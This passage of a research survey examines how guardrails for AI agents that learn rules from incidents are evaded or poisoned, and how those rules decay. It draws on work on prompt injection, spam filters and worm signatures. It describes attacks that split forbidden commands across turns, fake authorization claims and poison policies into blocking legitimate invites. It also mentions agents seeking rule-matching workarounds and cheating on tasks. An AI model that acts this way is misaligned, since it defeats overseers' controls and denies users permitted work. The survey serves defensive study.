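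In 50 of the 113 cases, the target itself matched one of the rules, so no permitted rewrite could succeed. The model got 38 of the other 63 (60%) past the scan and ran out of tries on the remaining 25. Five tries is very few compared with the thousands of queries spammers needed, but the spammers couldn't read the filter.

The 50 cases seem to support the idea that a rule lasts if it depends on something the attacker must keep. However, the experimenters required the attacker to keep the target, whereas a real attacker could often switch to a new address or write the same command differently. The rules also relied heavily on form. They matched a command that feeds text straight into the shell only if it appeared in a single line of a certain length that looked sufficiently random. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can easily evade such a precise length limit.

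They then gave the 38 successful rewrites back to CAITLYN, which learned one new rule that caught all of them. But CAITLYN accepts a rule only if it matches every attack in the batch it is learning from, so any rule it accepted had to catch all 38. The attacker didn't get to try again against the new rule.

The update raised the false positive rate on harmless texts from 0.4% to 2.0%. These rates are uncertain because the set of harmless texts seems to have been small. All the false positive rates from this set are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests that it contained 250 texts and that false alarms rose from one to five. Still, if every round of evasion and repair raised the rate by as many percentage points as this one, it would reach 10% after five more rounds.

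The test also covered only the scan. Nobody checked whether the 38 rewritten attacks would still have fooled an agent, and the rewriting may have made some of them ineffective.

### Learned patterns and learned policies

Patterns were easier to evade than general principles in the experiments in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, HARD, starts with attacks that succeeded against an agent. A model reads each attack and decides whether a pattern or a written policy would best prevent it. Other models then write a pattern that blocks certain tool calls, or revise the policy. The policy isn't strictly a guardrail, because it is part of the agent's own instructions and the agent can disregard it.

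The table shows attack success rates on tasks that HARD hadn't learned from. A "skill" is an add-on that gives an agent new abilities.

| | No defense | Patterns | Policy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed attacks** | | | | |
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 53.0% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Instructions hidden in content | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Tampered memory | 63.9% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
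| Tampered skill | 60.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| **Adaptive attacks** | | | | |
| Attacker revises the request after each try | 36.1% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| Attacker spreads the request over several turns | 30.9% | 26.5% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. For the combined version under fixed attacks, the paper's text instead gives 15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2%, in the same order. The difference may be because the text describes averages over four runs, while the table's figures look like the results of single runs. With either set of figures, the combined version does best, or ties for best, on fixed attacks.

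Patterns alone helped substantially against tampered memory but hardly at all against adaptive attackers. HARD wrote 97 patterns in five rounds for the attack spread over several turns. The attack's success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the tasks HARD learned from, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on new tasks, a difference of about two tasks out of 83.

In one of these attacks, the attacker assembled a forbidden command from harmless-looking pieces over several turns. The combined version had 18 patterns at that point, but none matched, so the agent ran the command. The policy-only version had learned general principles about disguised commands and requests that become harmful step by step, and with those instructions the agent refused.

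This may also explain why adding patterns to the policy raised the success rate of this type of attack from 4.8% to 12.1%. Ruan and colleagues think HARD wrote patterns for too many failures, which left the policy with fewer examples to generalize from. A quick fix for one incident can remove an example that would have supported a broader rule.

Written policies are weak in a different way, because an attacker can falsely claim to qualify for an exception. One attacker asked the agent to search for programs that run with administrator rights, calling it a security audit. A learned pattern blocked the search, but the learned policy allowed it for authorized administrators, and the agent accepted the request's wording as proof of authorization. Anyone can write such a request, but if the exception had depended on the permissions of the user's account, the attacker would have needed to break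 into a suitable account first.

The policy also did little against the attacker who revised each request after seeing the agent's response. Even the combined version reduced that attacker's successes from 30 to 22 out of 83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The attackers may not have been very strong, since they succeeded less often against the undefended agent than the fixed harmful requests did.

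The model that writes the rules also affects how much legitimate work the agent completes. In a test with tampered memory, using GPT-5.5 to write the patterns and policies cut the attack success rate from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the agent's average score on the users' own tasks during those attacks fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. With GLM-5.2, the model used for the main results, the attack success rate fell to 13.9% and the task score rose to 85.9%.

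### Published defenses under stronger attacks

A defense that stops every known attack may still be easy to break. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and against attempts to make a model produce harmful content, using attacks tailored to each defense. The original evaluations of most of these defenses reported attack success rates near zero. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

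Two defenses try to keep an agent focused on its user's request, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, people also found 265 successful attacks on one defense and 178 on the other.

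Another defense more closely resembles learning from incidents, because its developers optimized a protective instruction against a collection of earlier attacks. The tailored attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these instruction-based defenses in place and those that worked without them.

The team gave its attackers plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing that would take. It also tested each defense alone, though a company might combine several. The results therefore don't show how often criminals would succeed in practice, but they do show that a defense's success against old attacks is a poor guide to how it will perform once someone studies it.

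An attacker who can keep trying may get through even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer attempts. Developers who report an attack success rate should also report how many attempts the attacker had, what feedback the attacker received and whether the attacker could read the rules.

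### When the agents adapt

Agents can also adapt to a guardrail without any attacker. When OpenAI's reviewer denied an action, Codex often found a safer way to continue. But an agent under pressure to finish its task could instead look for a version of the action that the rule doesn't match. Agents that work together might learn such workarounds from one another if they can see what the others tried. Developers could test this by comparing agents that can read each other's blocked attempts with agents that can't.

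## How attackers make the system learn bad rules

Besides evading the existing rules, an attacker can feed the system cases chosen to make it learn a bad rule. Security researchers call this poisoning. False labels are the obvious way to do it, but several effective attacks use none. In these attacks, the system correctly recognizes an attack but learns a bad rule from it.

### One real attack, one bad policy

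*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents SED, which turns successful attacks into written policies. After each session, a judge model reads the whole trace. If it finds harm, a model writes policies that state when they apply, what to look for and how to respond. Before the agent's next task, SED picks up to three policies relevant to the request and adds them to the agent's instructions. It also adds the broader policies they fall under, which can catch new variants of an attack.

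SED's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work while reading content that may contain hidden instructions. SED cut the attack success rate from 49% to 0.42%, and the agent completed as many harmless tasks as before. But according to Noor and Jiang, the released code for that test uses the benchmark's answer key to decide which sessions to learn from. A company using SED would have no answer key, so Noor and Jiang let the judge decide.

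The attack on SED took place in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, with an agent that ran on a Nemotron model. It used the hidden instruction described earlier, which gets the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly labels the session harmful, but the policy-writing model then leaves out the detail that made the action harmful, namely that the request came from untrusted content. As a result, the agent refuses when its own user asks it to add a colleague.

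Noor and Jiang compared the poisoned SED with a clean one, which had learned from a different injection but not from this one. They froze both memories and had the agent attempt five legitimate tasks that involved adding or inviting people, ten times with each memory. The agent completed all 50 attempts with the clean memory but 18 of 50 with the poisoned one, refusing at least one task in every poisoned run. If the poison had made no difference, the chance that the ten runs with refusals would all be the poisoned ones would be 1 in 184,756.

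The size of the effect is less certain. In a second batch of ten runs, the poisoned agent completed 52% of the tasks, compared with 36% in the first batch, though every run again included a refusal.

The usual security measurements would not detect this damage. The original attack failed in all 60 attempts against the poisoned agent, which still completed every unrelated task. A developer who tracked only the attack success rate would conclude SED was working perfectly.

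One incident was enough, and further incidents of the same kind did not broaden the policy. When Noor and Jiang let SED continue through harmless sessions, the completion rate recovered to only about 60–65%, and requests to add several people at once remained a problem. They never saw SED delete the policy.

SED's design partly explains why. It doesn't store harmless sessions or refusals, and none of its four operations for filing a new policy deletes an old one. When a bad policy makes the agent refuse a legitimate request, SED therefore learns nothing from the mistake.

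### What the attack depends on

The attack works only if the agent follows the original injection, because an agent that ignores it produces no harmful trace for SED to learn from. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each followed the Slack instruction in seven of eight trials. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never followed it in eight trials each, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted all 16 attempts in a banking test.

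Better models should therefore make this attack harder. But these injections were fixed, and an attacker who adapts may succeed where they failed. If a company pooled the policies learned from all its agents, an attacker might also need to fool only the weakest one to restrict the rest. Noor and Jiang didn't test this.

They did test five more direct ways to corrupt SED, and all of them failed:

| What they tried | What happened |
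|---|---|
| Getting the attacker's instructions copied into a policy | The model wrote a defensive rule and left the instructions out |
| Adding many memories to crowd out a useful policy | SED retrieves policies by relevance, so the useful one still ranked high |
| Adding related policies that SED might merge into an unsafe one | SED kept or strengthened the protection |
| Putting false evidence of harm in a tool's output | The judge gave the right verdict in all ten cases |
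| Splitting a harmful outcome into harmless-looking steps | The judge recognized the harm in all three cases |

The judge seems to rely on what the agent did, not on what a document claims happened. That makes false evidence a poor way to poison SED. However, ten cases are too few to rule out a success rate as high as 26%, and three are too few to rule out 63%.

### Bad policies without an attacker

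The judge can also start the process by mistakenly labeling legitimate but sensitive actions harmful. In Noor and Jiang's tests, it sometimes mislabeled actions such as adding an internal colleague to a channel or summarizing a restricted channel for someone with access to it, and SED then wrote a policy against them. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

Le and colleagues had already seen a similar problem. They took 14 policies that SED had learned from 11 harmful sessions and gave them to an agent doing harmless tasks. The agent's score on those tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and its refusal rate rose from zero to 5.1%. When they let SED keep learning during the harmless tasks, the score was 63.1%.

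Some of those tasks had a legitimate goal but involved a suspicious step, such as paying an investigator through a hidden site on the Tor network. The judge labeled these sessions harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar tasks. The extra loss is small and may partly be due to chance, but the tasks were supposed to be harmless, so learning from them offered SED little benefit.

An attacker might be able to exploit such mistakes even when the agent resists injections. The attacker would only need to get the agent to do something legitimate that the judge often misclassifies.

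### Poisoned spam filters

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that a spammer could make SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, block good mail by sending it unusual spam. The recipient correctly labels these messages as spam, and the filter learns from them.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Apart from an adjustment for rare words, the score is:

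*score* = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

Here *s* is the share of spam that contains the word, and *h* is the share of good mail that does. If a filter is trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 good ones, a word that appears in one of the spam messages and ten of the good ones scores 0.0002/(0.0002 + 0.002), or about 0.09, which makes it a sign of good mail. If the spammer then sends 101 messages that all contain the word, *s* rises to 102/5,101, or about 0.02, and the score rises to 0.91, which makes the word a strong sign of spam.

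Common words change less. A word that appears in 100 of the spam messages and 1,000 of the good ones also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises it only to 0.16. The attack therefore does most damage through less common words, such as names and technical terms, which often distinguish one person's mail from another's.

Nelson and colleagues filled each attack message with the 90,000 most common words from an online discussion network, to affect as many words as possible. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, the spam filter SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good messages. A user might then turn the filter off, which would let all the spam through.

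The 1% figure makes the attack look more discreet than it was, because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the training mail, they contained 6.4 times as much text as all the original messages combined, measured in words and similar units. A limit on message length would have made the attack much harder.

A focused version of the attack needs far less text. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The company sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the competitor's name and products. In a test with 20 target messages and 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. As with SED, the attack harmed only one kind of legitimate activity, so overall accuracy would barely change.

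### Worm signatures that were too broad or too narrow

Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. In the early 2000s, researchers built systems to block them. These systems collected suspicious network traffic, looked for strings of bytes that the samples shared, called signatures, and blocked any traffic that contained them. As with guardrails that learn from incidents, attackers could make these systems learn bad rules.

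Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how to make such a system block legitimate traffic. Nelson and colleagues describe Chung and Mok's attack on a system called Autograph. The attacker's computer first behaves suspiciously enough for Autograph to start learning from its traffic. The computer then sends traffic that resembles ordinary requests, and Autograph writes rules that block those requests for everyone. Unlike the attacks on SED and SpamBayes, this one works because the system wrongly treats harmless samples as harmful.

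Attackers can also make a signature too narrow. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, a system that could build a signature from every feature its worm samples had in common. They gave each copy of a simulated worm 400 irrelevant features. Polygraph's signature then required all 400, as well as the features the worm needed. To evade the signature, the worm dropped one irrelevant feature. When Polygraph saw the new version and corrected the signature, the worm dropped another. The signature was useless until Polygraph had seen 400 samples.

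The simulation had a million vulnerable computers and 1,000 monitored addresses. Without the irrelevant features, Polygraph needed five samples to learn a good signature, by which time the worm had infected 4,990 computers. With them, the worm infected 330,000, even though the simulation favored the defense by assuming that Polygraph recognized every sample correctly and that each new signature reached every computer instantly.

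Another version of Polygraph added up evidence from many features, much like a naive Bayes spam filter. With a suitable threshold, dropping features didn't help the worm. But Newsome and colleagues found a different attack, in which the worm includes features from an unusual type of legitimate request. Each copy carries only some of them, so legitimate requests that have them all look more suspicious than the worm, and the filter can't block the worm without blocking those requests too.

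Rules for agents can also include irrelevant features, such as line length in CAITLYN's learned rules. AutoSpec is less exposed because it can choose only from the predicates in its library, so an attacker can't mislead it by planting 400 features that those predicates don't represent.

### Mistakes that no pattern learner can avoid

A better algorithm can reduce these mistakes but not eliminate them. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) adapted results from learning theory to prove lower bounds on the number of mistakes made by any algorithm that learns by extracting patterns from samples an adversary can influence. The bounds hold under assumptions common in research on such algorithms.

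A simplified example, which isn't from the paper, shows how such a limit arises. An attack needs one particular feature out of 400, and the other 399 are decoys. Both attacks and harmless traffic can contain any combination of decoys, so a few samples aren't enough to identify the feature that matters.

Now the learner sees a case with 200 of the 400 features. Blocking it is a mistake if the essential feature is among the 200 that are absent, and allowing it is a mistake if the essential feature is among the 200 that are present. Either mistake leaves 200 possible features. The next case splits those into two groups of 100, and so on. Whatever method a deterministic learner uses, some choice of the essential feature will make it wrong at least eight times, because 400 can be halved eight times before only one possibility remains. In general, the minimum is about log₂ *n* mistakes for *n*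 features.

Eight mistakes may be tolerable for spam, but not when each one could mean a deleted database. The mistakes can be false positives or missed attacks. A learner like Polygraph, which avoids false positives by blocking only cases with every suspected feature, does much worse because each missed attack may rule out just one decoy.

This argument assumes that the learner has data only on which features are present. If it can also analyze what a feature does, it may not need to guess. Newsome and colleagues recommend such analysis over treating samples as opaque "bags of bits". For example, a deletion rule could check which files a command removes.

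### Moving the baseline slowly

Some guardrails learn what is normal and flag whatever departs from it, rather than checking against a list of harmful actions. An attacker who understands this can stay just inside the limit, so that each accepted action shifts what the system treats as normal.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured the effect on a system for agents that schedule machine maintenance, using simulated jet engine data. A model uses an engine's sensor readings to predict how many more cycles the engine can run. ConfGuard compares each prediction with the last 30 it accepted. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs, so ConfGuard sends a prediction to a person if it departs too far from that pattern.

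The attacker tampers with the sensors to make a healthy engine look worn out, so the agent orders urgent maintenance. An attacker with only one chance to do this without setting off an alarm could succeed at 4.6% of the points tested on healthy engines. An attacker who kept tampering, and moved each prediction only as far as ConfGuard would accept, succeeded at 63.8% of them. ConfGuard did not catch this second attacker on any engine before the harm occurred.

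ConfGuard already excluded rejected predictions from its history and used the median of the accepted ones to limit the influence of any single bad value. Neither protection helped against a series of bad values that had all passed the check, and such an attack could need as few as four steps. However, the simulated attacker could choose any prediction that sensor tampering could produce, so 63.8% is an upper limit for this type of attack.

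Arunkumar and colleagues then updated the baseline only at simulated inspections, which the attacker couldn't influence. The attacker's success rate fell to 48.0% with an inspection every 25 cycles. With an inspection every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, slightly higher than with no inspections, because the old baseline no longer matched the engine's condition.

The same could happen to a guardrail that learns how many files an agent normally deletes. If the guardrail allows 10% more deletions each day than the day before, an agent that starts at ten files could be deleting more than 10,000 a day 73 days later without breaking the rule. A fixed maximum would stop this, as long as the system can't raise the maximum by itself.

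An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can do something easier and set off the alarm on purpose. Arunkumar and colleagues did this by tampering with the sensors, which made ConfGuard send 96.1% of decisions to a person. The agent made no bad decisions, but it did almost no work.

### False reports

When the labels come from users' reports, an attacker can file false reports. On social platforms, groups of users can coordinate to report the same post and get it removed. Attackers could similarly report a competitor's tool as dangerous to an agent guardrail, or report correct blocks as mistakes until the system loosens a rule.

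In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how false feedback affects the guardrail of the same name, which stores its lessons as memories and retrieves the relevant ones for each new request. When they added false lessons at a rate of 20%, labeling harmless requests as harmful, wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. When the false lessons labeled harmful requests as harmless, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%.

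The effect was small partly because Membrane retrieved the false lessons at most 7.5% of the time, and a relevance check removed over a third of those. An attacker who could write directly to Membrane's memory did more damage, raising wrongful refusals to 32.1%, but still didn't get more harmful requests through. These figures are averages over many kinds of request, so a group that aimed all its false reports at one subject could do more damage there.

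The simplest defense is to limit how much each reporter counts. If LiSA counted each account only once toward the five confirmations a policy needs, an attacker would need five accounts instead of one. That may be a serious obstacle inside a company, where each account belongs to an employee, but not on a service where anyone can sign up for free.

Giving more weight to reports from people with a good record makes the attack even harder, but an attacker can build a good record by submitting accurate reports before submitting a false one. Limits on reporters also don't protect against Noor and Jiang's attack, which needs only one incident and no reporter.

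### Testing what a new case teaches

Developers can measure how each new case changes the system before letting it keep what it learned. Nelson and colleagues tested this on the SpamBayes spam filter. For each message they wanted to check, they trained a small filter on 20 other messages, with and without that message, and compared how many of 50 further messages it classified correctly. They did this five times, with different sets of 20 and 50 messages, and averaged the results.

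Each dictionary attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more good messages on average, while ordinary spam never added more than 4.4. A simple cutoff therefore caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, quotes a message in which Justin Mason of SpamAssassin suggested that SpamBayes adopt the method.

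However, the method failed against the focused attack, which targets a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the damage may not show up in tests on old mail. The same problem came up with Chung and Mok's attack on worm signatures. Some researchers had suggested checking each new signature against a collection of normal traffic. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that this doesn't work if the traffic has certain common characteristics, and they described two attacks that it can't stop.

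Noor and Jiang's broadness check partly avoids this problem by using test cases written for each new rule. A model writes eight legitimate requests for the type of action the rule covers, without seeing the tasks used in the evaluation. The rule counts as too broad if it would block these requests, or if it restricts adding, inviting or granting access regardless of who asked. The policy-writing model can then try up to twice to narrow it. If neither attempt works, the system keeps the narrowest version that still detects the attack.

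On Nemotron, the check raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 52% to 88%. Of the 25 rules proposed, 15 were already narrow enough, the check corrected nine, and one remained too broad. But Noor and Jiang built part of the check around adding people and granting access, the same actions their attack targeted, so it might work less well on a rule about deleting files or sending payments.

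### Showing the system what to allow

An alternative is to give the system a legitimate example along with each attack. Each lesson in Membrane pairs the conditions for blocking a request with the conditions for allowing a similar one. In its designers' tests on agents, Membrane wrongly refused an average of 6.3% of harmless requests, compared with 26.2% without the paired learning. It still let many attacks through, including 53.2% of those that used persuasion.

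Noor and Jiang gave SED a matching legitimate example when it wrote its policy. This raised task completion on Nemotron from 52% to 82%, close to the result of the broadness check. On gpt-oss-120b, task completion was 44% for the poisoned version, 60% with the check, and 72% with the example. The uncertainty is too large to say which method is better overall.

One example may not cover every kind of legitimate request. The Nemotron agent added several people at once in only three of ten runs with a single example, but in eight of ten with the broadness check, whose invented requests included such cases. Every attack in Membrane's tests came with a harmless counterpart, but in real use someone would have to find or write one.

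Even with the broadness check, half of the Nemotron runs had at least one failure. In some cases the agent refused a legitimate request even though the policy contained the right exception, because the request looked so much like the attack. SED's policies are only instructions that the agent has to interpret. A code rule outside the agent would apply the exception exactly, if it could tell who made the request.

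### What a person should confirm

Having a person confirm each incident would not have stopped Noor and Jiang's attack, because the incident was real and a careful reviewer would have agreed with the judge. The reviewer also needs to see the proposed rule and legitimate actions it would block. They could then confirm that the incident was an attack but reject a rule that stops the agent from adding people to channels.

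Review also takes time. For Membrane, Choi and colleagues reduced the weight of unreviewed memories to a tenth, and wrongful refusals under the strongest attack fell from 32.1% back to 10.8%. But the lower weight in effect switched those memories off until they were reviewed. Membrane ranks memories by multiplying their weight by their similarity to the request, which ranges from 0 to 1. An unreviewed memory can score at most 0.1, while a reviewed one can score about 0.5 even if it is unrelated to the request. In the test, Membrane never retrieved the poisoned memories.

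Membrane would also ignore a genuine lesson from an unreviewed incident, so a new attack could keep working until someone reviewed it. Until then, the agent could ask the user before taking any action that a rule learned from the incident would block. The user's answers would give the reviewer some evidence about whether the rule was too broad.

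## How long learned rules keep working

A learned rule can stop working even if nobody attacks it or tampers with the system that learned it. Let *x* be everything the log records about an action, and let *y* be whether the action is harmful. Concept drift is a change over time in either P(*x*), the distribution of records in the agent's traffic, or P(*y* | *x*), the probability that an action with a given record is harmful. Researchers usually call a change in P(*x*) "virtual" drift and a change in P(*y* | *x*) "real" drift, according to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023).

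Suppose a company's agents have only edited code, and the company now has them manage its servers too. This changes P(*x*), the distribution of the agents' actions. The old rules still classify the old actions correctly. Shutting down the server that takes customers' payments was always harmful, but no rule covers it because no agent could do it before. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) treats the arrival of entirely new kinds of case as a special form of virtual drift.

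A change in P(*y* | *x*) makes an existing rule wrong. Suppose an agent once emailed payroll data to a stranger, and the company learned a rule against sending payroll files to outside addresses. A year later, the company hires an outside firm to run its payroll, and the rule blocks the file that the agent now has to send every month. A safe action can also become harmful. For example, deleting files from a scratch folder becomes harmful when someone starts to keep their only copy of a dataset there.

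Better logs can turn some real drift into virtual drift. If the log recorded the company's contracts with outside firms, the rule could check for a contract, and hiring the payroll firm would change only the traffic. Developers can also detect virtual drift without labels by comparing new logs with old ones. If only P(*y* | *x*) changes, the logs look the same as before, so developers need new labels to detect the change.

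### How quickly spam rules faded

Some features of spam lasted for years, but spam filters fell behind within weeks if nobody retrained them.

Mason measured how the SpamAssassin rule that had waited four months for a release performed on mail from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule, which recognized a certain format of the markers that separate the parts of a message, matched 17.46% of the spam in the collection and no legitimate mail. Its effectiveness stayed about even while it was public in the source code but not yet released, declined a little after the release, and then faded slowly. In May 2005 it still caught a good portion of spam. But Mason chose this rule to show that some very successful rules can last, so it may not be typical.

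Terry Sullivan reached a similar conclusion in 2004. Juntunen (2004), who supplied the spam, summarized the finding as spam changing much more slowly than people commonly think. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) describes how Sullivan applied SpamAssassin's rules to 2,500 messages and condensed the results into two composite measures. Together they kept 86% of the information, with 70% in the measure that stayed stable over time and 16% in the one that changed. However, the analysis could detect only changes in features that SpamAssassin already checked, so it would have missed a new trick that no rule covered.

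Pu and Webb studied individual spam techniques in 2006. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports Pu and Webb's results alongside a replication. Of the 495 SpamAssassin tests in the original study, 236 (48%) matched techniques that had died out or nearly died out by the end, and 64 (13%) matched techniques that had persisted. The other 195 fluctuated or showed mixed trends. In the replication, 51% were extinct and 31% persisted. But Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own definitions, which could count a technique as extinct if it had been absent all along.

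Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The rules introduced in each release except the newest matched spam less often after the release date. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. The team concluded that spammers were dropping techniques once filters detected them. That may be partly right, but developers wrote the rules from spam they already had, so the rules would probably have fitted the previous year's spam best even if no spammer had reacted.

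*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) gives clearer evidence, from Hotmail, that spammers react to filters. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters as numeric codes. This trick was easy to detect and had disappeared by 2004. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible code rose from 7% to 15%, because spammers could do this in many ways and some were hard to detect. Spammers also adapted to some defenses within a week of launch, even though those defenses had worked well on years of old mail.

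Yet filtering as a whole didn't get worse. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that learning filters did about as well on new mail as on old if they had recent examples to learn from. A student project, *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), also found that SpamAssassin was about as effective after two years in which both it and spam had changed. Spammers may have been rotating their techniques without getting better overall at evading filters. A filter that people maintain can therefore keep working much longer than most of its rules.

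Old rules also remained useful because spammers didn't all change at once. Guerra and colleagues classed 41% of the messages as "classical" spam. The 2002 release caught 57% of these, and the 2009 release caught 97%. Even in 2010, the newest release was the best match for only 60% of spam.

### Why some rules outlast others

Rules about a message's structure can stop working, even though structure is usually harder for a spammer to change than wording. Anyone can reword a message, but its structure usually comes from a bulk-mail program that the spammer didn't write. Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated copies of these programs and couldn't get updates. Guerra and colleagues found that some structural features disappeared after SpamAssassin released rules against them, while others became more common. The table gives the share of spam with each feature before and after the rule's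 release.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid message ID in the style of Microsoft Outlook | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Sending computer gives a name made of four numbers | 2% | 9% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |

A bad message ID is a mistake in the program, so its maker can fix it once for every customer who updates. The numeric names probably lasted for a different reason. They are typical of home computers, and by 2007 spammers could rent infected home computers for as little as $3 a month each. To evade the rule about numeric names, spammers would have had to disguise these computers or give up a very cheap way to send mail.

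Rules that match specific wording can also last. SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* describes a rule that looked for the phrase "My Wife, Jody" and kept matching spam for many years, because people who send chain letters often copy the text word for word. How long a rule works therefore depends on who controls the feature it checks, and on whether that person is able to change it and has a reason to.

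An agent's vendor controls some of the features that rules check, such as tool names and formats. If an update renames the shell tool, every rule that refers to the old name stops working as soon as a user installs the update.

### Whether to keep the rules secret

Attackers can read a published rule and learn what to avoid. SpamAssassin's developers accept this but argue that publishing rules is still worthwhile. Many spammers never read the rules. Those who do may have to wait months for a new version of their bulk-mail program, and some keep using old versions for years. Outsiders can also test a public rule on far more mail than its developer has, and they often find weaknesses in it.

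The developers also argue that secrecy doesn't work very well. AOL kept its method of recognizing repeated messages secret, but the manual for one bulk-mail program explained that the program added random text to defeat that method. The spammers had apparently worked it out by trial and error, possibly with test accounts. Mason's rule also suggests that secrecy helps little, since its effectiveness held steady while it was public but not yet in a release. If the affected spammers responded at all, they seem to have responded to blocked mail rather than to the source code.

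This reasoning comes from a project that publishes its rules, and it depends partly on who the target is. Mason thought spammers might have cared less about SpamAssassin than about AOL's many users. At Hotmail, spammers probed the filter from test accounts before a campaign, and some kept monitoring those accounts while the campaign ran. A widely used agent is more like Hotmail than SpamAssassin in this respect. Its attackers can also have a model read any published rules, as in the test of CAITLYN.

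Keeping rules secret makes attacks harder, but it also prevents users from finding out why a rule blocked their work. Developers should therefore write rules that would still work if attackers could read them. They can keep a few details secret without much loss to users, such as which passwords are decoys and which cases they use for testing.

### When the model changes

A new model can suddenly change an agent's traffic, partly because newer models take on longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, rates each model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour, though on easier tasks.

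The longer a task, the more likely a rule is to wrongly block at least one action, even if its false positive rate stays the same. Suppose a one-hour task takes 50 actions, and a rule wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000. The chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. If a 27-hour task takes 27 times as many actions, the chance is about 74%.

Models also differ in how often they misbehave. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on how often agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Suppose a guardrail flags 90% of the runs with cheating and 1% of the honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that involve cheating, would be 99% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 89% with Gemini 4 Neon and 42%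 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If a company switched from either Gemini model to GPT-6.2 Astra, most of its alarms would be false, even though the guardrail's error rates hadn't changed.

Model updates affect a guardrail more directly when it reads the model's internal state. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that score a prompt using the numbers a model computes while reading it. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

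A common test of classifiers would not have shown this. It measures how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and the result never changed by more than 0.0058 in the main comparisons. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold.

Developers can correct the false positive rate without new labels. They keep a set of harmless prompts, score them with the updated model, and move the threshold until it flags 1% of them again. But this gives an attacker another way to tamper with the guardrail, because with 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. When Shire and Kim made 1% of the stored prompts harmful ones that the probe scored very high, the threshold rose so much that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

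Moving the threshold also can't help a detector that gives attacks and harmless text similar scores. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested one such detector, ProtectAI-v2, on instructions hidden in documents. Even with a threshold chosen for those documents, it missed at least 98% of the attacks when false positives were kept to 1%.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter response for monitors that compare an agent's reasoning with an approved baseline. When the provider releases a new model version, the company suspends the agent, builds a new baseline from scratch, and restores the agent only after it passes validation. This avoids comparing the new model's reasoning with the old model's baseline. But companies would lose their agents for a while after every update, which would give them a reason to delay updates, including ones that make the model safer.

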